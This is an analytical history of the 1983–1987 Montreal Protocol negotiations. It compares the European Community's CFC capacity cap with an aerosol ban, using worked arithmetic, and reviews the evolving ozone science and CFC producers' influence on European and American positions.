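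The Commission saw three advantages in limiting capacity. A limit would stop growth in every use with more certainty than separate rules for each kind of product. It would also leave the market to find the cheapest way of saving CFCs, by recycling them, replacing them or changing the technology. It would be easier to monitor, because CFCs had few producers and many thousands of users. The 20 companies that reported to the trade association made about nine tenths of the world's supply. The Commission added that the Community had run its own cap without any particular problem.

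The Montreal Protocol's design supports the point about monitoring. McDonald explains that it regulated each country's production, consumption and trade, rather than the users of CFCs, because users were so scattered and so hard to monitor and control. But even with a small number of factories to count, other governments could not easily check the Community's cap unless its member governments published their figures. When UNEP asked for capacity figures in 1981, Britain supplied only the total of 480 kt and said Community rules on commercial confidentiality prevented it from giving national figures. West Germany gave no capacity figure, citing rules on competition, and Italy acknowledged the request but sent no data, according to UNEP's *A Review of Government Responses to Governing Council Decision 8/7B and 9/13B* (1982). Canada supplied figures, but noted that its law treated production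 data as proprietary.

The Commission illustrated the effect of a worldwide cap by applying the Community's ratio of capacity to production, 1.55, to the reporting companies' 1983 output of 645 kt. This gave a ceiling of about 1,000 kt, which the Commission considered safe and which was far below the levels that uncontrolled growth would reach. Nobody had added up the world's capacity, and producers outside the Community may have had proportionally more or less idle plant.

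The Commission also answered the complaint that its ceiling was too high to matter. It said that the Community would reach 480 kt by 2000 if exports and sprays stayed constant and other uses kept growing as they had since 1976. According to its sales figures, those other uses had grown by 6.2 percent a year, and at that rate production would reach the ceiling in 1999. At 3 percent, the rate the Commission had used to illustrate the danger of growth, production would not reach it until about 2016. The Commission therefore assumed faster growth when showing that its cap would soon take effect than when showing that a ban on sprays would fail. It could fairly reply that 3 percent was a cautious assumption for the world and that European sales were growing faster. Exports were also growing, by 13 percent between 1983 and 1984, which would have brought the date closer.

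### A spray ban and a capacity cap compared

The same sales figures can be used to compare the two approaches in their pure form, which means an immediate end to all CFCs in sprays on one side and a cap at 1,000 kt with no restriction on sprays on the other. The comparison below is simple arithmetic and comes from neither side's papers. It treats the reporting companies' customers as a single country and assumes that demand for every permitted use grows by 3 percent a year from 1983.

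The ban removes 212 kt at once and leaves 433 kt. The saving lasts until growth in the remaining uses brings output back to 645 kt:

433 × 1.03ⁿ = 645, so n = ln(645/433) / ln(1.03) ≈ 13.5 years

The cap removes nothing at first and starts to bind only when demand reaches 1,000 kt:

645 × 1.03ⁿ = 1,000, so n = ln(1,000/645) / ln(1.03) ≈ 14.8 years

| Year | No controls (kt) | Ban on sprays (kt) | Cap at 1,000 kt (kt) |
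|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 645 | 433 | 645 |
| 1993 | 867 | 582 | 867 |
| 2003 | 1,165 | 782 | 1,000 |
| 2013 | 1,566 | 1,051 | 1,000 |
| 2023 | 2,104 | 1,412 | 1,000 |
| 2033 | 2,828 | 1,898 | 1,000 |

Each side was right about the weakness of the other's proposal. Under the ban, output returns to its starting level by 1996 or 1997 and then keeps rising. The cap has no effect on output until about 1998. With faster growth, both happen sooner. At 4.5 percent, the ban's reduction is gone in about nine years and the cap starts to limit output in about ten.

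From 1983 to 1997 the ban allows total production of about 8,050 kt and the cap about 12,000 kt, a difference of about six years' output at the 1983 rate. Yearly output under the ban overtakes output under the cap in about 2012, but the running total stays lower under the ban until about 2030. Because CFCs accumulate, the running total is the better guide to how much chlorine reaches the stratosphere, at least over a few decades. After 2030 the total is higher under the ban, because yearly output is then above 1,700 kt and still growing, while the cap holds it at 1,000 kt.

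The cap would have been slow to take effect because the Community wanted to set it above actual output. A cap at actual output would have taken effect immediately and prevented growth. Governments could also have combined the two measures. The ban and a cap at 645 kt would together have brought an immediate cut of a third and kept output from ever rising above its 1983 level. The Community's own expert said that a cap should be accompanied by restrictions on use, but he meant the 30 percent cut that the Community had already made.

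Demand grew faster than in this example. According to McDonald's figures, the reporting companies' output reached 806 kt in 1987, which implies growth of nearly 6 percent a year from 1983. At that rate, output would have reached 1,000 kt by about 1991. The Commission was therefore right to warn about growth, and its cap would have taken effect sooner than its critics feared. But the cap would still have followed eight years of rising emissions and allowed output more than 50 percent above the 1983 level.

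### Objections and replies

The experts questioned the cap closely in October 1984, four months before the Commission's paper. Several said that a measure with no effect on the ozone layer within five years could not count as a remedy for the risk from current production, according to UNEP's *Report of the Working Group on its Work* (1984). The Community's cap was very unlikely to have such an effect because a third of the Community's capacity was idle. Production would have had to grow by more than 9 percent a year to reach 480 kt within five years of 1983.

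The American expert added in January 1985 that a late cap would also be painful. By the time it took effect, countries would depend more on CFCs and would have to make larger cuts, including in uses that were more essential than sprays and harder to replace. The Community thought scarcity would push users towards the cheapest savings. These might well have been in sprays, depending on how much CFC sprays still used by then. A country that had already removed CFCs from its sprays would have had to find the savings in refrigerators and foams.

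Other questions concerned trade, since a country with a cap could still import CFCs and companies could move production to countries without one. The Community's expert confirmed that a cap did not restrict imports, but said that the Community monitored them and had seen no substantial shift towards foreign suppliers. He added that customs officers could enforce a limit if one became necessary. To address relocation, governments could license each company's capacity. The Community's experience was weak evidence on imports, because its producers could still meet any increase in demand from idle plant, and buyers would have a reason to look abroad only after the cap had begun to limit supply. The February proposal still contained no limit on imports, although the Commission criticised one of the Toronto Group's options for the same omission.

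Some experts feared that a cap would give existing producers a monopoly. The Community's expert answered that governments should also encourage substitutes, so nobody's share of the market was guaranteed. This met only part of the objection, because although substitutes would compete with CFCs, no new company could start making CFCs unless an existing producer gave up capacity. Once demand exceeded the limit, prices would probably rise and the existing producers would profit. Higher prices might have encouraged users to use less, but the cap also gave a protected position to the companies that had caused the problem.

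The cap would also have benefited existing producers unequally. One expert pointed out that it discriminated against countries whose factories were already running near full capacity. At 3 percent growth, a country using 95 percent of its capacity would reach its limit in less than two years, while the Community would have about 15. UNEP recorded no reply to this objection. A cap set as a percentage of actual production would have avoided the problem but removed the Community's room to grow.

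The hardest question of fairness concerned developing countries. Most had no CFC factories, so a freeze on capacity would have prevented them from building any and forced them to buy from countries that already had them. Several experts thought this might discourage them from joining the protocol. In October 1984 the Community's expert accepted that countries without capacity might need special arrangements but had none to suggest. The February proposal improved on this with a clause on vital needs, which the Toronto Group's text lacked, but the clause did not say how much new capacity a developing country could build or who would decide which needs were vital.

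According to UNEP's report, an expert "speaking on behalf of EEC" also said that immediate emission cuts would bring a quicker benefit than a cap. The attribution may be a mistake, because this was the Toronto Group's position and was far from everything else the Community said at the session.

The Community's main defence was that its ceiling, though high, was safe. Its expert recalled an estimate from UNEP's scientific committee that growth of 3 percent a year in CFC emissions, together with changes in other gases, might reduce ozone by 3.5 percent. He said this would require a sevenfold increase in production, and that the Community's industry could never increase its own production by more than half. At 3 percent growth, a sevenfold increase takes about 66 years, which matches the committee's date of 2050. In January 1985 the Community's expert repeated the argument to the UNEP group,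 acknowledging that the ceiling was above current production but saying it was not high enough to permit a catastrophe.

Another expert had already pointed out that the 3.5 percent estimate used in this defence relied heavily on the assumption that atmospheric methane would keep increasing. In the models, this increase offset part of the damage from chlorine, but scientists had only six or seven years of methane measurements. If methane stopped rising, the same amount of CFCs would destroy more ozone, and the ceiling that the Community considered safe might be too high. The expert added that total ozone was not the only concern, because changes in temperature and in trace gases at different heights could affect the climate.

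## What scientists could and could not show between 1983 and 1987

Both sides took their forecasts of ozone loss from UNEP's scientific committee, and the forecasts kept changing. Governments that wanted to wait could point to a predicted loss that had shrunk by about three quarters in five years, while those that wanted to act could answer that the new figure depended on unregulated gases and on models that had not been fully tested. In 1985, British scientists reported a loss over Antarctica that no model had predicted.

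### The search for a trend

Ground stations measured total column ozone with the Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares sunlight at ultraviolet wavelengths that ozone absorbs strongly with sunlight at wavelengths it absorbs weakly. The committee reviewed the records in April 1983 and found no evidence that total ozone had changed by more than 2 percent between 1958 and 1982, according to UNEP's *Report of the Sixth Session* (1983). Three studies of the 1970s estimated a rise of 1 percent, with an error of about 1.5 percent either way, which was too small to distinguish from no change.

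The monitoring network could easily have missed a small loss of ozone. Checks had found calibration errors of more than 7 percent in a few instruments. About two thirds of the stations lay between 30 and 60 degrees north, and about a third did not report regularly. Ozone also rose and fell by one to several percent over periods of years. The committee concluded that the network could not detect a man-made change since 1970 smaller than 2 percent, and perhaps not one smaller than 4 percent.

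Total ozone could also stay the same while ozone at particular heights changed. CFCs should have had their clearest effect near 40 km, but volcanic dust distorted the readings there, and analysts using much the same data disagreed about the trend. Lower down, between 2 and 8 km, balloons over northern middle latitudes had recorded a rise in ozone of about 20 percent between 1967 and 1981. The committee thought this rise might have partly offset a loss in the stratosphere.

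### The assessment of October 1984

Robert Watson, an atmospheric chemist at NASA, presented the committee's next assessment to the negotiators in October 1984. About five years earlier, models had predicted that total ozone would eventually fall by 18 percent if production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 stayed at its 1977 rate. The same calculation now gave a loss of 3 to 5 percent.

Both figures assumed that methane, carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide stayed constant, so the whole fall came from a better understanding of the chemistry rather than any change in what industry released. A sceptic could fairly expect more large revisions, but had no assurance from the record that they would also be downward.

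The other gases were in fact increasing. Watson gave current growth rates of 1 to 2 percent a year for methane, 0.5 percent for carbon dioxide and 0.2 percent for nitrous oxide. If these rates continued, the models projected no decrease in total ozone for the next few decades. CFC emissions would have to grow by 3 percent a year to produce a 3.5 percent loss of ozone by 2050.

Observations from 1970 to 1980 showed no trend in total ozone. The models did not predict one by then, so its absence was not evidence against the theory, but Watson warned that the agreement between models and observations did not prove the theory right either. In 1983 Japan objected that nobody had established that the ozone layer was changing. This was accurate but did little to show that CFCs were safe. According to UNEP, ozone between 32 and 40 km had fallen by a statistically meaningful amount during the decade,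 as the models predicted, although both the measurements and the calculations were uncertain.

### How other gases offset the loss

More methane protects ozone in the stratosphere because it ties up more of the free chlorine as hydrogen chloride (Cl + CH₄ → HCl + CH₃). Nearer the ground, methane takes part in the smog reactions that make ozone, which adds to the total ozone column. Carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows some of the reactions that destroy ozone there.

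In a summary for policymakers, UNEP (1986) put the largest percentage losses of ozone from CFCs at about 40 km and most of the ozone gain from methane in the lower atmosphere. The two could cancel out in the total, and ultraviolet light at the ground might then not increase, but the changes in ozone at different heights would still alter temperatures and possibly the climate.

Methane's protection would also not last as long as the threat from CFCs, because methane stays in the atmosphere for about 10 years and CFCs for about 100. If methane emissions stopped growing, the extra protection would soon level off, while chlorine from CFCs would continue to accumulate. A policy that relied on methane to offset CFCs therefore depended on a pollutant that was also uncontrolled. Scientists did not know whether methane was increasing because rice fields and cattle were producing more of it or because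 carbon monoxide pollution was slowing its removal.

### The chlorine threshold

Watson also reported that ozone loss might stop rising in proportion to chlorine. Michael Prather, Michael McElroy and Steven Wofsy of Harvard University described this effect in the journal *Nature* in 1984. It depends on a reaction in which nitrogen dioxide captures chlorine monoxide, the form in which chlorine takes part in the destruction of ozone:

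ClO + NO₂ → ClONO₂

The product, chlorine nitrate, temporarily stores chlorine in a harmless form. While the stratosphere holds much more reactive nitrogen than chlorine, this reaction can absorb a large share of any chlorine added. As the amount of chlorine approaches that of reactive nitrogen, little nitrogen is left to react with it, so additional chlorine stays active and ozone loss accelerates.

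If methane and nitrous oxide stayed constant, the models showed an ozone loss of more than 10 percent once chlorine reached 15 to 20 parts per billion. If those gases kept increasing, CFC production would have to grow by more than 3 percent a year to cause that much loss. The stratosphere held only about 2.5 parts per billion of chlorine in 1987.

UNEP's later figures make it possible to test the Community's claim that its capacity cap would rule out a catastrophe. Constant emissions of CFC-11 and CFC-12 at the rate of the mid-1980s would eventually bring chlorine to about 8 parts per billion, including 1 part from natural sources. Doubling emissions would bring it to about 15. This gives a simple rule:

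eventual chlorine ≈ 1 + 7 × (emissions ÷ emissions in the mid-1980s)

The companies that reported to the industry's trade association made 694 kt of the two gases in 1984. The Commission's illustrative worldwide ceiling of 1,000 kt was 1.44 times that amount, which implies about 11 parts per billion. The ceiling would therefore have kept the two gases below the threshold, as the Commission claimed. But it did not cover the other compounds that supplied about a quarter of the man-made chlorine in the stratosphere, some of which were accumulating by 7 to 10 percent a year.

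By August 1986 better models, which calculated changes by latitude as well as height, showed no threshold below 25 parts per billion of chlorine. Ozone loss in them remained proportional to chlorine up to at least that level, which would not be reached for 80 years even if CFC emissions grew by 3 percent a year. UNEP concluded that scientists no longer considered the "chlorine catastrophe" a danger. This weakened the arguments that the American expert and the Commission had each based on the threshold in early 1985. Growth in emissions was still unsafe, because at 3 percent a year they would double about every 25 years, and a proportional response to chlorine would still lead to large ozone losses.

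### Two readings of the same assessment

At the end of his presentation in October 1984, Watson told the negotiators that humanity was in effect performing "one giant experiment" on the atmosphere, with consequences nobody could know for certain. Some experts cited the assessment's many uncertainties and asked whether constant emissions would eventually cause any ozone loss. One thought the evidence too weak to single out CFCs for regulation. Another replied that governments often had to make environmental decisions under uncertainty, and urged them to act on CFCs now and leave open the option of acting on other substances later.

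The assessment contained both a mild forecast and a warning that the forecast was not very reliable, so both camps could quote it accurately. Those who wanted to wait argued that the predicted loss was small and that the models were too uncertain to justify controls. These arguments did not fit together well, because models that uncertain could not show that continued emissions were safe either. The Community's expert nevertheless used their forecast of a 3.5 percent loss to defend a ceiling well above current production. The case for early action depended less on the forecast being right, since it required only that a serious loss be plausible and slow to reverse, but it did not settle how large a cut was worth its cost.

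### The loss over Antarctica

In May 1985, two months after governments had adopted the Vienna Convention without CFC controls, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* a large fall in ozone over the Survey's Halley Bay station each southern spring. No model had predicted it. The Survey had measured total ozone there with Dobson instruments since 1957, and the three scientists found the fall by comparing recent years with the earlier record. They suspected chlorine from CFCs, but their instruments measured only ozone, so they could not show what was destroying it.

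By February 1986 UNEP's committee estimated that October ozone had fallen by about 40 percent since 1957, with most of the loss since the mid-1970s, according to UNEP's *Executive Summary of the Assessment of Ozone Layer Modification* (1986). Satellite measurements showed significant decreases as far north as 45 degrees south, but none farther north. The models had predicted a global loss of a few percent over many decades, but the observed regional loss was far larger and occurred within about ten years.

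Scientists disagreed about the cause. One possibility was that winds had changed and were bringing less ozone to the region. Another was chemical. In 1986 Susan Solomon, Rowland and two colleagues proposed that reactions on the surface of cloud particles in the cold polar stratosphere could release chlorine from both of the compounds that normally store it:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When sunlight returned in spring, it would split the chlorine molecules into atoms that could attack ozone. Most models lacked this kind of reaction because they treated the stratosphere only as a mixture of gases. UNEP's policy paper of August 1986 therefore left open both the cause of the loss and whether it was an early sign of global damage or would remain confined to Antarctica.

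The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole showed that the models were missing something important, though it did not yet prove that CFCs had destroyed the ozone. It also showed that the models could badly underestimate ozone loss as easily as overestimate it. The gradual fall in forecasts since 1979 had encouraged the expectation that any errors would be overestimates.

### The assessments of 1986

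In early 1986, the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP published *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, the largest scientific review so far, with contributions from about 150 scientists. UNEP's committee used the new research in its February assessment, which again found no significant trend in total ozone worldwide. Ozone in the middle and upper stratosphere appeared to have fallen by 2 to 3 percent between 1970 and 1980, but the result depended on a correction for volcanic dust.

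The committee modelled three paths for emissions of CFC-11 and CFC-12, each with the other gases growing at their current rates. Constant emissions produced almost no change in total ozone. If emissions grew by less than 1.5 percent a year, the ozone loss stayed below 3 percent over 70 years. At 3 percent growth, the loss reached 10 percent and was increasing rapidly. In October 1984 Watson had forecast a loss of 3.5 percent by 2050 for the same rate of growth, so the forecast had nearly tripled in 16 months.

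The committee also expected total ozone to change about four times as much at the poles as at the equator. In one calculation, spring ozone at 80 degrees north fell by 11 percent by 2030 even with constant CFC emissions. That calculation left out rising carbon dioxide, which might have reduced the loss. Even so, it gave northern countries reason to distrust a reassuring global average, and in April 1987 Norway cited the danger of large losses at high latitudes.

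If all CFC emissions stopped in 2000, the models projected that ozone would keep falling for another 5 to 10 years, but by less than 1 percent more. Recovery from the loss already built up would then take tens to hundreds of years. A gradual reduction in emissions would lengthen both the decline and the recovery.

### The comparison of models at Würzburg

European and American delegates left the February 1987 session with very different forecasts. The United States had presented an Environmental Protection Agency analysis based on a single simplified model, and other governments could not judge how reliable it was. Tolba later told delegates he had feared that the disagreement would become an excuse for doing nothing.

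UNEP therefore brought seven scientists from Belgium, Britain, Norway and the United States to Würzburg, in West Germany, on 9 and 10 April. They calculated the effects of nine possible sets of controls, which differed only in the substances covered, the size of the cuts, compliance and the growth of methane. They ran all nine through the simplified model, then checked it against four other models on a sample of four cases.

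The models' forecasts of ozone loss agreed within a factor of two, according to UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987). They predicted losses of 6.1 to 10.2 percent by 2050 if industrial countries froze only CFC-11 and CFC-12, four fifths of those countries complied, and developing countries' use kept growing. If the whole world froze emissions of all the main ozone-depleting gases at 1990 levels, the predicted loss stayed below 2 percent.

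| Date of forecast | Assumption about CFCs | Assumption about methane and other trace gases | Loss of total ozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1979 | CFC-11 and CFC-12 constant at 1977 rate | Constant | 18% eventually |
| October 1984 | CFC-11 and CFC-12 constant at 1977 rate | Constant | 3–5% eventually |
| October 1984 | CFC-11 and CFC-12 growing 3% a year | Growing | 3.5% by 2050 |
| 1986 | CFC-11 and CFC-12 constant at 1980 rate | Growing | Almost none |
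| 1986 | CFC-11 and CFC-12 growing 3% a year | Growing | 10% after 70 years |
| April 1987 | Partial freeze on CFC-11 and CFC-12 only | Growing | 6.1–10.2% by 2050 |
| April 1987 | Worldwide freeze on all main ozone-depleting gases at 1990 levels | Growing | Less than 2% by 2050 |

The assumptions about who would comply mattered more than the choice of model. Under the partial freeze, world emissions of CFC-11 were projected to rise from 298 kt in 1985 to 990 kt in 2050. Even if every industrial country halved its use, emissions would still reach 657 kt, because the agency assumed that developing countries already used about a quarter of the gas and would use much more. Representatives of European CFC producers questioned that share and the projected growth. Their doubts were reasonable, since the scientists themselves called these estimates uncertain and said they had the largest effect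 on the results. In six simpler scenarios that UNEP circulated on 24 April, the results also depended strongly on whether developing countries' share was 10 or 25 percent.

When negotiations resumed on 27 April, Tolba told delegates that scientific disagreement could no longer justify opposing controls. He was right that the main models now agreed, but their agreement did not show how accurate the forecasts were. The Würzburg scientists had warned that the models shared much of the same chemistry, so an error in it could shift all their forecasts together. They also noted that nobody had adequately tested any of the models against the real atmosphere.

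It also strengthened the case for controlling more than two gases. A scientific subgroup at the April session compared substances by their ozone-depleting potential, the loss that a given mass causes relative to the same mass of CFC-11:

| Substance | Ozone-depleting potential | World production in 1985 (kt) | Production × potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 1.0 | 340 | 340 |
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 440 | 440 |
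| CFC-113 | 0.8 | 160 | 128 |
| Halon 1301 | 10 | about 10 | 100 |
| Halon 1211 | 3 | about 10 | 30 |
| Methyl chloroform | 0.1 | 550 | 55 |
| CFC-22 | 0.05 | 210 | 10.5 |

The last column, calculated by multiplying the subgroup's figures, adds up to about 1,100. CFC-11 and CFC-12 account for about 70 percent of it and CFC-113 for about 12 percent. The two halons, bromine compounds used to put out fires, account for another 12 percent with only 20 kt of production, although their potentials were provisional. The subgroup recommended that governments regulate all long-lived, fully halogenated chemicals as a group, because industry might otherwise replace CFC-11 and CFC-12 with gases that were nearly as harmful. According to UNEP's record of the same session, the Community's representative said that its proposals covered only CFC-11 and CFC-12 and that adding others would depend on the science.

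### Whether negotiators set the ozone hole aside

Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, played down the Antarctic hole's influence in his memoir, *Ozone Diplomacy*, but the records of the talks support him only in part. In December 1986 William Mansfield, UNEP's deputy executive director, opened the first session on the protocol by pointing to the hole and its deepening over the previous ten years. Argentina's representative said he was particularly worried about the hole because it was near the southern tip of South America. UNEP also gave the delegates the policy paper that described the loss as unexplained.

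Negotiators left the Antarctic ozone hole out of the calculations they used to compare controls. The models at Würzburg could not reproduce it, and the April subgroup's conclusions do not mention Antarctica. The Würzburg scientists did warn more generally that unexplained changes might occur and that the protocol might need a way to respond quickly.

The ozone hole could also influence governments without being included in a forecast. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, argues that it led people to see ozone depletion as a sudden and visible loss rather than a slow thinning over many years, and drew policymakers' attention to the problem. The negotiators therefore seem to have set the hole aside as evidence for particular cuts while still treating it as a reason to worry.

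The cause of the Antarctic ozone hole was still unsettled when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. During those weeks, aircraft flying into the hole from southern Chile found high levels of chlorine monoxide where ozone was low. Scientists announced the first results about two weeks after the Protocol was adopted. The Ozone Trends Panel reported a worldwide decline in ozone in 1988. UNEP's summary of the first scientific reviews under the Protocol listed the Antarctic hole among four major findings since the signing that had heightened concern about chlorine and bromine.

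### Where British and French doubts were sound

Britain was right in 1983 that forecasts of ozone loss had fallen, and the October 1984 assessment strengthened the point. British scientists had also recognised early that other pollution could offset some of the damage. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1980)339* (1980) cites a British report that emphasised carbon dioxide and fertilisers, which seemed to reduce the loss from CFCs appreciably. Later models supported the general idea of offsetting, and methane proved especially important.

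But the reassurance depended on emissions staying roughly constant. Reported output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 rose by a little over 7 percent in 1984, the second such rise in a row. Britain could reply that output had only returned to its 1977 level, so two years of rapid growth did not establish a long-term trend. However, the Community's case for a capacity cap relied on projections of decades of growth. A government that cited this projected growth to oppose a spray ban could not consistently assume constant emissions when arguing that the danger was small.

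Britain also had good reason to want its own calculations, because the United States had relied on one simplified model. In March 1987 William Waldegrave, a minister at the Department of the Environment, told Parliament that a model in development at Cambridge would let his department assess the UNEP scenarios independently (Hansard, 1987). The model would calculate ozone by latitude as well as height. When scientists compared models at Würzburg a few weeks later, the simplified American model gave somewhat less ozone loss than the others. The Norwegian model, which also included latitude, gave the largest global loss, so the greater realism gave no reason to expect a smaller problem.

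By then official British science no longer gave much reassurance that controls could wait. Watson and seven others had drafted UNEP's 1986 policy paper at the Department of the Environment in London, and it forecast a 10 percent ozone loss at 3 percent growth. In 1987 the government's Stratospheric Ozone Review Group gave the same estimates as that paper for how long CFCs last and how long ozone would keep declining after emissions stopped. A transcript on McSpotlight (1994), a website about a libel case that McDonald's brought in London, shows a barrister reading out the group's summary.

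French objections are harder to test against the science because those that UNEP attributes to France mostly concern procedure. The voluntary code of conduct that France backed with Britain and Italy in January 1984 was more relevant to the science because it came with a study of all the substances that might affect ozone. A broad study was sensible, since halons and CFC-113 turned out to matter, but the weakness was making binding controls wait for it. Whatever the study found, five years of CFC-11 and CFC-12 at the 1984 rate would come to almost 3,500 kt of long-lived gas.

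West Germany, another sponsor of that proposal, had drawn a different conclusion by April 1987. Its representative accepted that nobody had yet established a strict causal link between CFC emissions and harm to human health. But he argued that the atmosphere responded so slowly that proof would probably come too late for effective countermeasures, and he called for severe worldwide restrictions on all CFCs.

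## Producers and domestic politics in Europe and North America

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and both sides in the UNEP talks had large producers at home. The leading producers were DuPont and Allied in the United States, ICI in Britain, Atochem in France, Hoechst in West Germany and Montedison in Italy. Grundmann lists all of these except Montedison as the five firms that dominated world production. The companies sold much the same gases, but a treaty would affect American and European firms differently because the United States had banned CFC sprays.

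### What the producers had to lose

DuPont was the largest CFC producer. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) puts its share in the mid-1970s at more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. The Los Angeles Times reported in *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* that DuPont still made nearly 25 percent of the world's CFCs in September 1987, and in *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* that the whole CFC market was worth about $2.7 billion a year in 1988.

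European producers were bigger as a group. In 1986 the companies that reported to the trade association made 749 kt of CFC-11 and CFC-12. McDonald attributes 372 kt of this to the Community and 238 kt to the United States. His figures also show where the Community's output went:

| Use or destination, 1986 | CFC-11 and CFC-12 (kt) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Sprays | 136 | 37% |
| Foams | 83 | 22% |
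| Refrigeration | 27 | 7% |
| Solvents and other uses | 13 | 4% |
| Exports | 111 | 30% |

An American-style spray ban would have taken away more than a third of these sales, and more if foreign customers had also stopped filling spray cans with CFCs. It would have cost American producers very little, since they had already lost most of that business. A percentage cut in all uses would have been harder for the United States than for the Community. As McDonald points out, the Community could halve its use of the two gases simply by ending their use in sprays, while the United States would have to find savings in refrigeration, air conditioning and foams.

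Exports gave European producers another reason to prefer a cap on capacity. CFCs were cheap relative to the cost of shipping them, so companies usually built plants near large markets. The Community nevertheless sold 30 percent of its output abroad, and a worldwide freeze on capacity would have protected those exports against competition from new factories.

The Community's producers were also using more of their capacity. They used 65 percent of their 480 kt in 1983, and their 1986 output was 77 percent of the same figure. The comparison is rough because Spain joined the Community in 1986 and the later figure may include its factories. But it suggests that the cap was getting closer to limiting production, even though more than 100 kt of capacity was still idle.

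The French government had a direct financial interest. In 1989 it owned 58 percent of Elf Aquitaine, Atochem's parent company, according to McDonald.

### How three governments could hold the Community's line

The Commission could negotiate only within a mandate from the Council of Ministers. Environmental measures at the time rested on articles of the Treaty of Rome that required every member's consent, so a single government could block a stricter position. If the ministers failed to agree, the existing rules stayed in force. This favoured Britain, France and Italy, which found those rules acceptable, over Denmark and the Netherlands, which wanted stricter ones.

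A Dutch or Danish veto of a weak mandate would have achieved little, because it would have left the Community with no position. Neither country could easily join the Toronto Group's treaty either, since the Commission held that no member could sign without the Community. The Netherlands did make its disagreement public in October 1984 by submitting its own text at the session where the Community's expert presented the capacity cap.

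The division remained in May 1986, when UNEP held a workshop in Rome to prepare for new negotiations. According to UNEP's *Report of the First Part of the Workshop* (1986), the Dutch official Kakebeeke pointed to recent growth in production and wanted the workshop to adopt the conclusions of UNEP's scientific committee. Fiona McConnell, of Britain's Department of the Environment, replied that a workshop was not the place to judge another meeting's results.

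They also disagreed about forecasts. An American consultant had reviewed the papers that governments and industry submitted, and proposed testing controls against CFC growth of 1.2, 2.5 and 3.8 percent a year until 2050. Kakebeeke was willing to use these rates as long as the report stated their weaknesses. McConnell thought it very unwise to present any percentages as a consensus, and another British official said that arbitrary figures would do. Everyone accepted the Commission representative's proposal of a range of 0 to 5 percent, but this settled almost nothing, because over 65 years the range runs from no growth to a 24-fold increase.

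British caution about forecasts was reasonable, since economists had a poor record of predicting CFC demand more than a few years ahead. But this caution weakened the Community's own case for a capacity cap, which depended on a projection of decades of growth.

The Commission's scientific adviser also produced a result that favoured the other side. Guy Brasseur, who had reviewed the science for the Commission in 1980, presented new calculations in September 1986 at UNEP's second workshop, in Leesburg, Virginia. In these calculations, according to UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986), adding a spray ban to a capacity cap reduced the possible ozone loss in 2100 from 4 to 3 percent. That is a quarter less loss, a substantial benefit from a measure the Commission had said would make little difference in the long run.

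The ministers had to give the European Commission new authority before formal talks resumed. The Commission's request, *Authorization of the Commission to participate in the negotiations for a protocol* (1986), is dated 20 November, and the ministers decided on 24 November, a week before the first session opened in Geneva.

### Company employees in national delegations

UNEP's participant lists for the two workshops include employers, and they show staff of CFC producers under several countries. Montefluos, in the table below, was Montedison's fluorine business, and ISC Chemicals was Britain's only CFC producer besides ICI.

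| Country | Rome, May 1986 | Leesburg, September 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| France | Atochem employee, the only French participant | Same Atochem employee and one environment ministry official |
| Italy | Montefluos employee, one of six participants | Same Montefluos employee, the only Italian participant |
| West Germany | Kali-Chemie employee and one environment agency official | Same Kali-Chemie employee, one official and one legal scholar |
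| Britain | ISC Chemicals employee, one of six | Same ISC Chemicals employee, one of four |
| Netherlands | One official, no company employee | AKZO employee and two officials |
| United States | DuPont employee representing the US industry alliance, one of eight | Allied employee, one of fourteen |

Companies also attended through trade associations. An ICI employee spoke for the European chemical industry's federation at both workshops. At Leesburg, the Atochem employee was listed under both the federation and France. DuPont sent staff through the International Chamber of Commerce.

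It made sense to invite producers' employees, because producers knew the most about output, costs and substitutes, and the workshops were meant for discussion, not negotiation. But according to the lists, an Atochem employee was the only person at Rome who could put the French view. He questioned how UNEP could claim data on about 85 percent of world production when only 18 of some 170 requests for information had brought a reply. Kakebeeke answered that the figure was roughly right.

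The American group was more mixed. It included an economist from the Environmental Defense Fund, whereas no Community member's list included anyone from an environmental group. Its members also disagreed in public. John Hoffman of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) presented a study that put the savings from replacing CFCs with hydrocarbons in American sprays at $165 million. Donald Strobach, the DuPont employee, said the study had weaknesses, and a British trade official agreed.

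The evidence for the formal negotiations is thinner. UNEP's *List of Participants* (1987) for the February session in Vienna gives names but not employers. Comparing it with the workshop lists shows that Friedrich Radlwimmer of the Austrian Chemical Association was one of Austria's representatives. By contrast, Joseph Glas, the director of DuPont's CFC business, attended the December 1986 session in Geneva as an observer. He published an account of the meeting, Glas (1987), in *First Session of the ad hoc Working Group*.

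Contacts at home were routine too. In March 1988, after the Montreal Protocol was signed, a British minister told Parliament that his officials kept "in close touch" with both British producers (Hansard, *Chlorofluorocarbon Gases*, 1988). The same record shows that environment and trade officials also met regularly with producers and users about how to carry out the Protocol.

These links show that the French and Italian governments relied heavily on producers for technical expertise and had few other experts present to challenge them. They do not prove that companies wrote their governments' positions. The Netherlands had a CFC producer, AKZO, and still pressed for stricter controls. It may have found a commercial opportunity in them, since the Dutch government had paid for extensive research on dimethyl ether, a propellant that does not harm ozone, and AKZO later patented a refrigerant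 that contained it.

### Why American firms wanted their competitors bound

American CFC producers began losing customers who made aerosol sprays before the government acted. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFC propellants. Other companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. The later federal ban made the loss permanent. American producers had more production capacity than they needed, and for over a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation.

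European producers continued to sell CFCs for sprays after the US aerosol ban. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the ban. Grundmann describes the American manufacturers' demand for a level playing field as an important argument in the lead-up to the Montreal Protocol.

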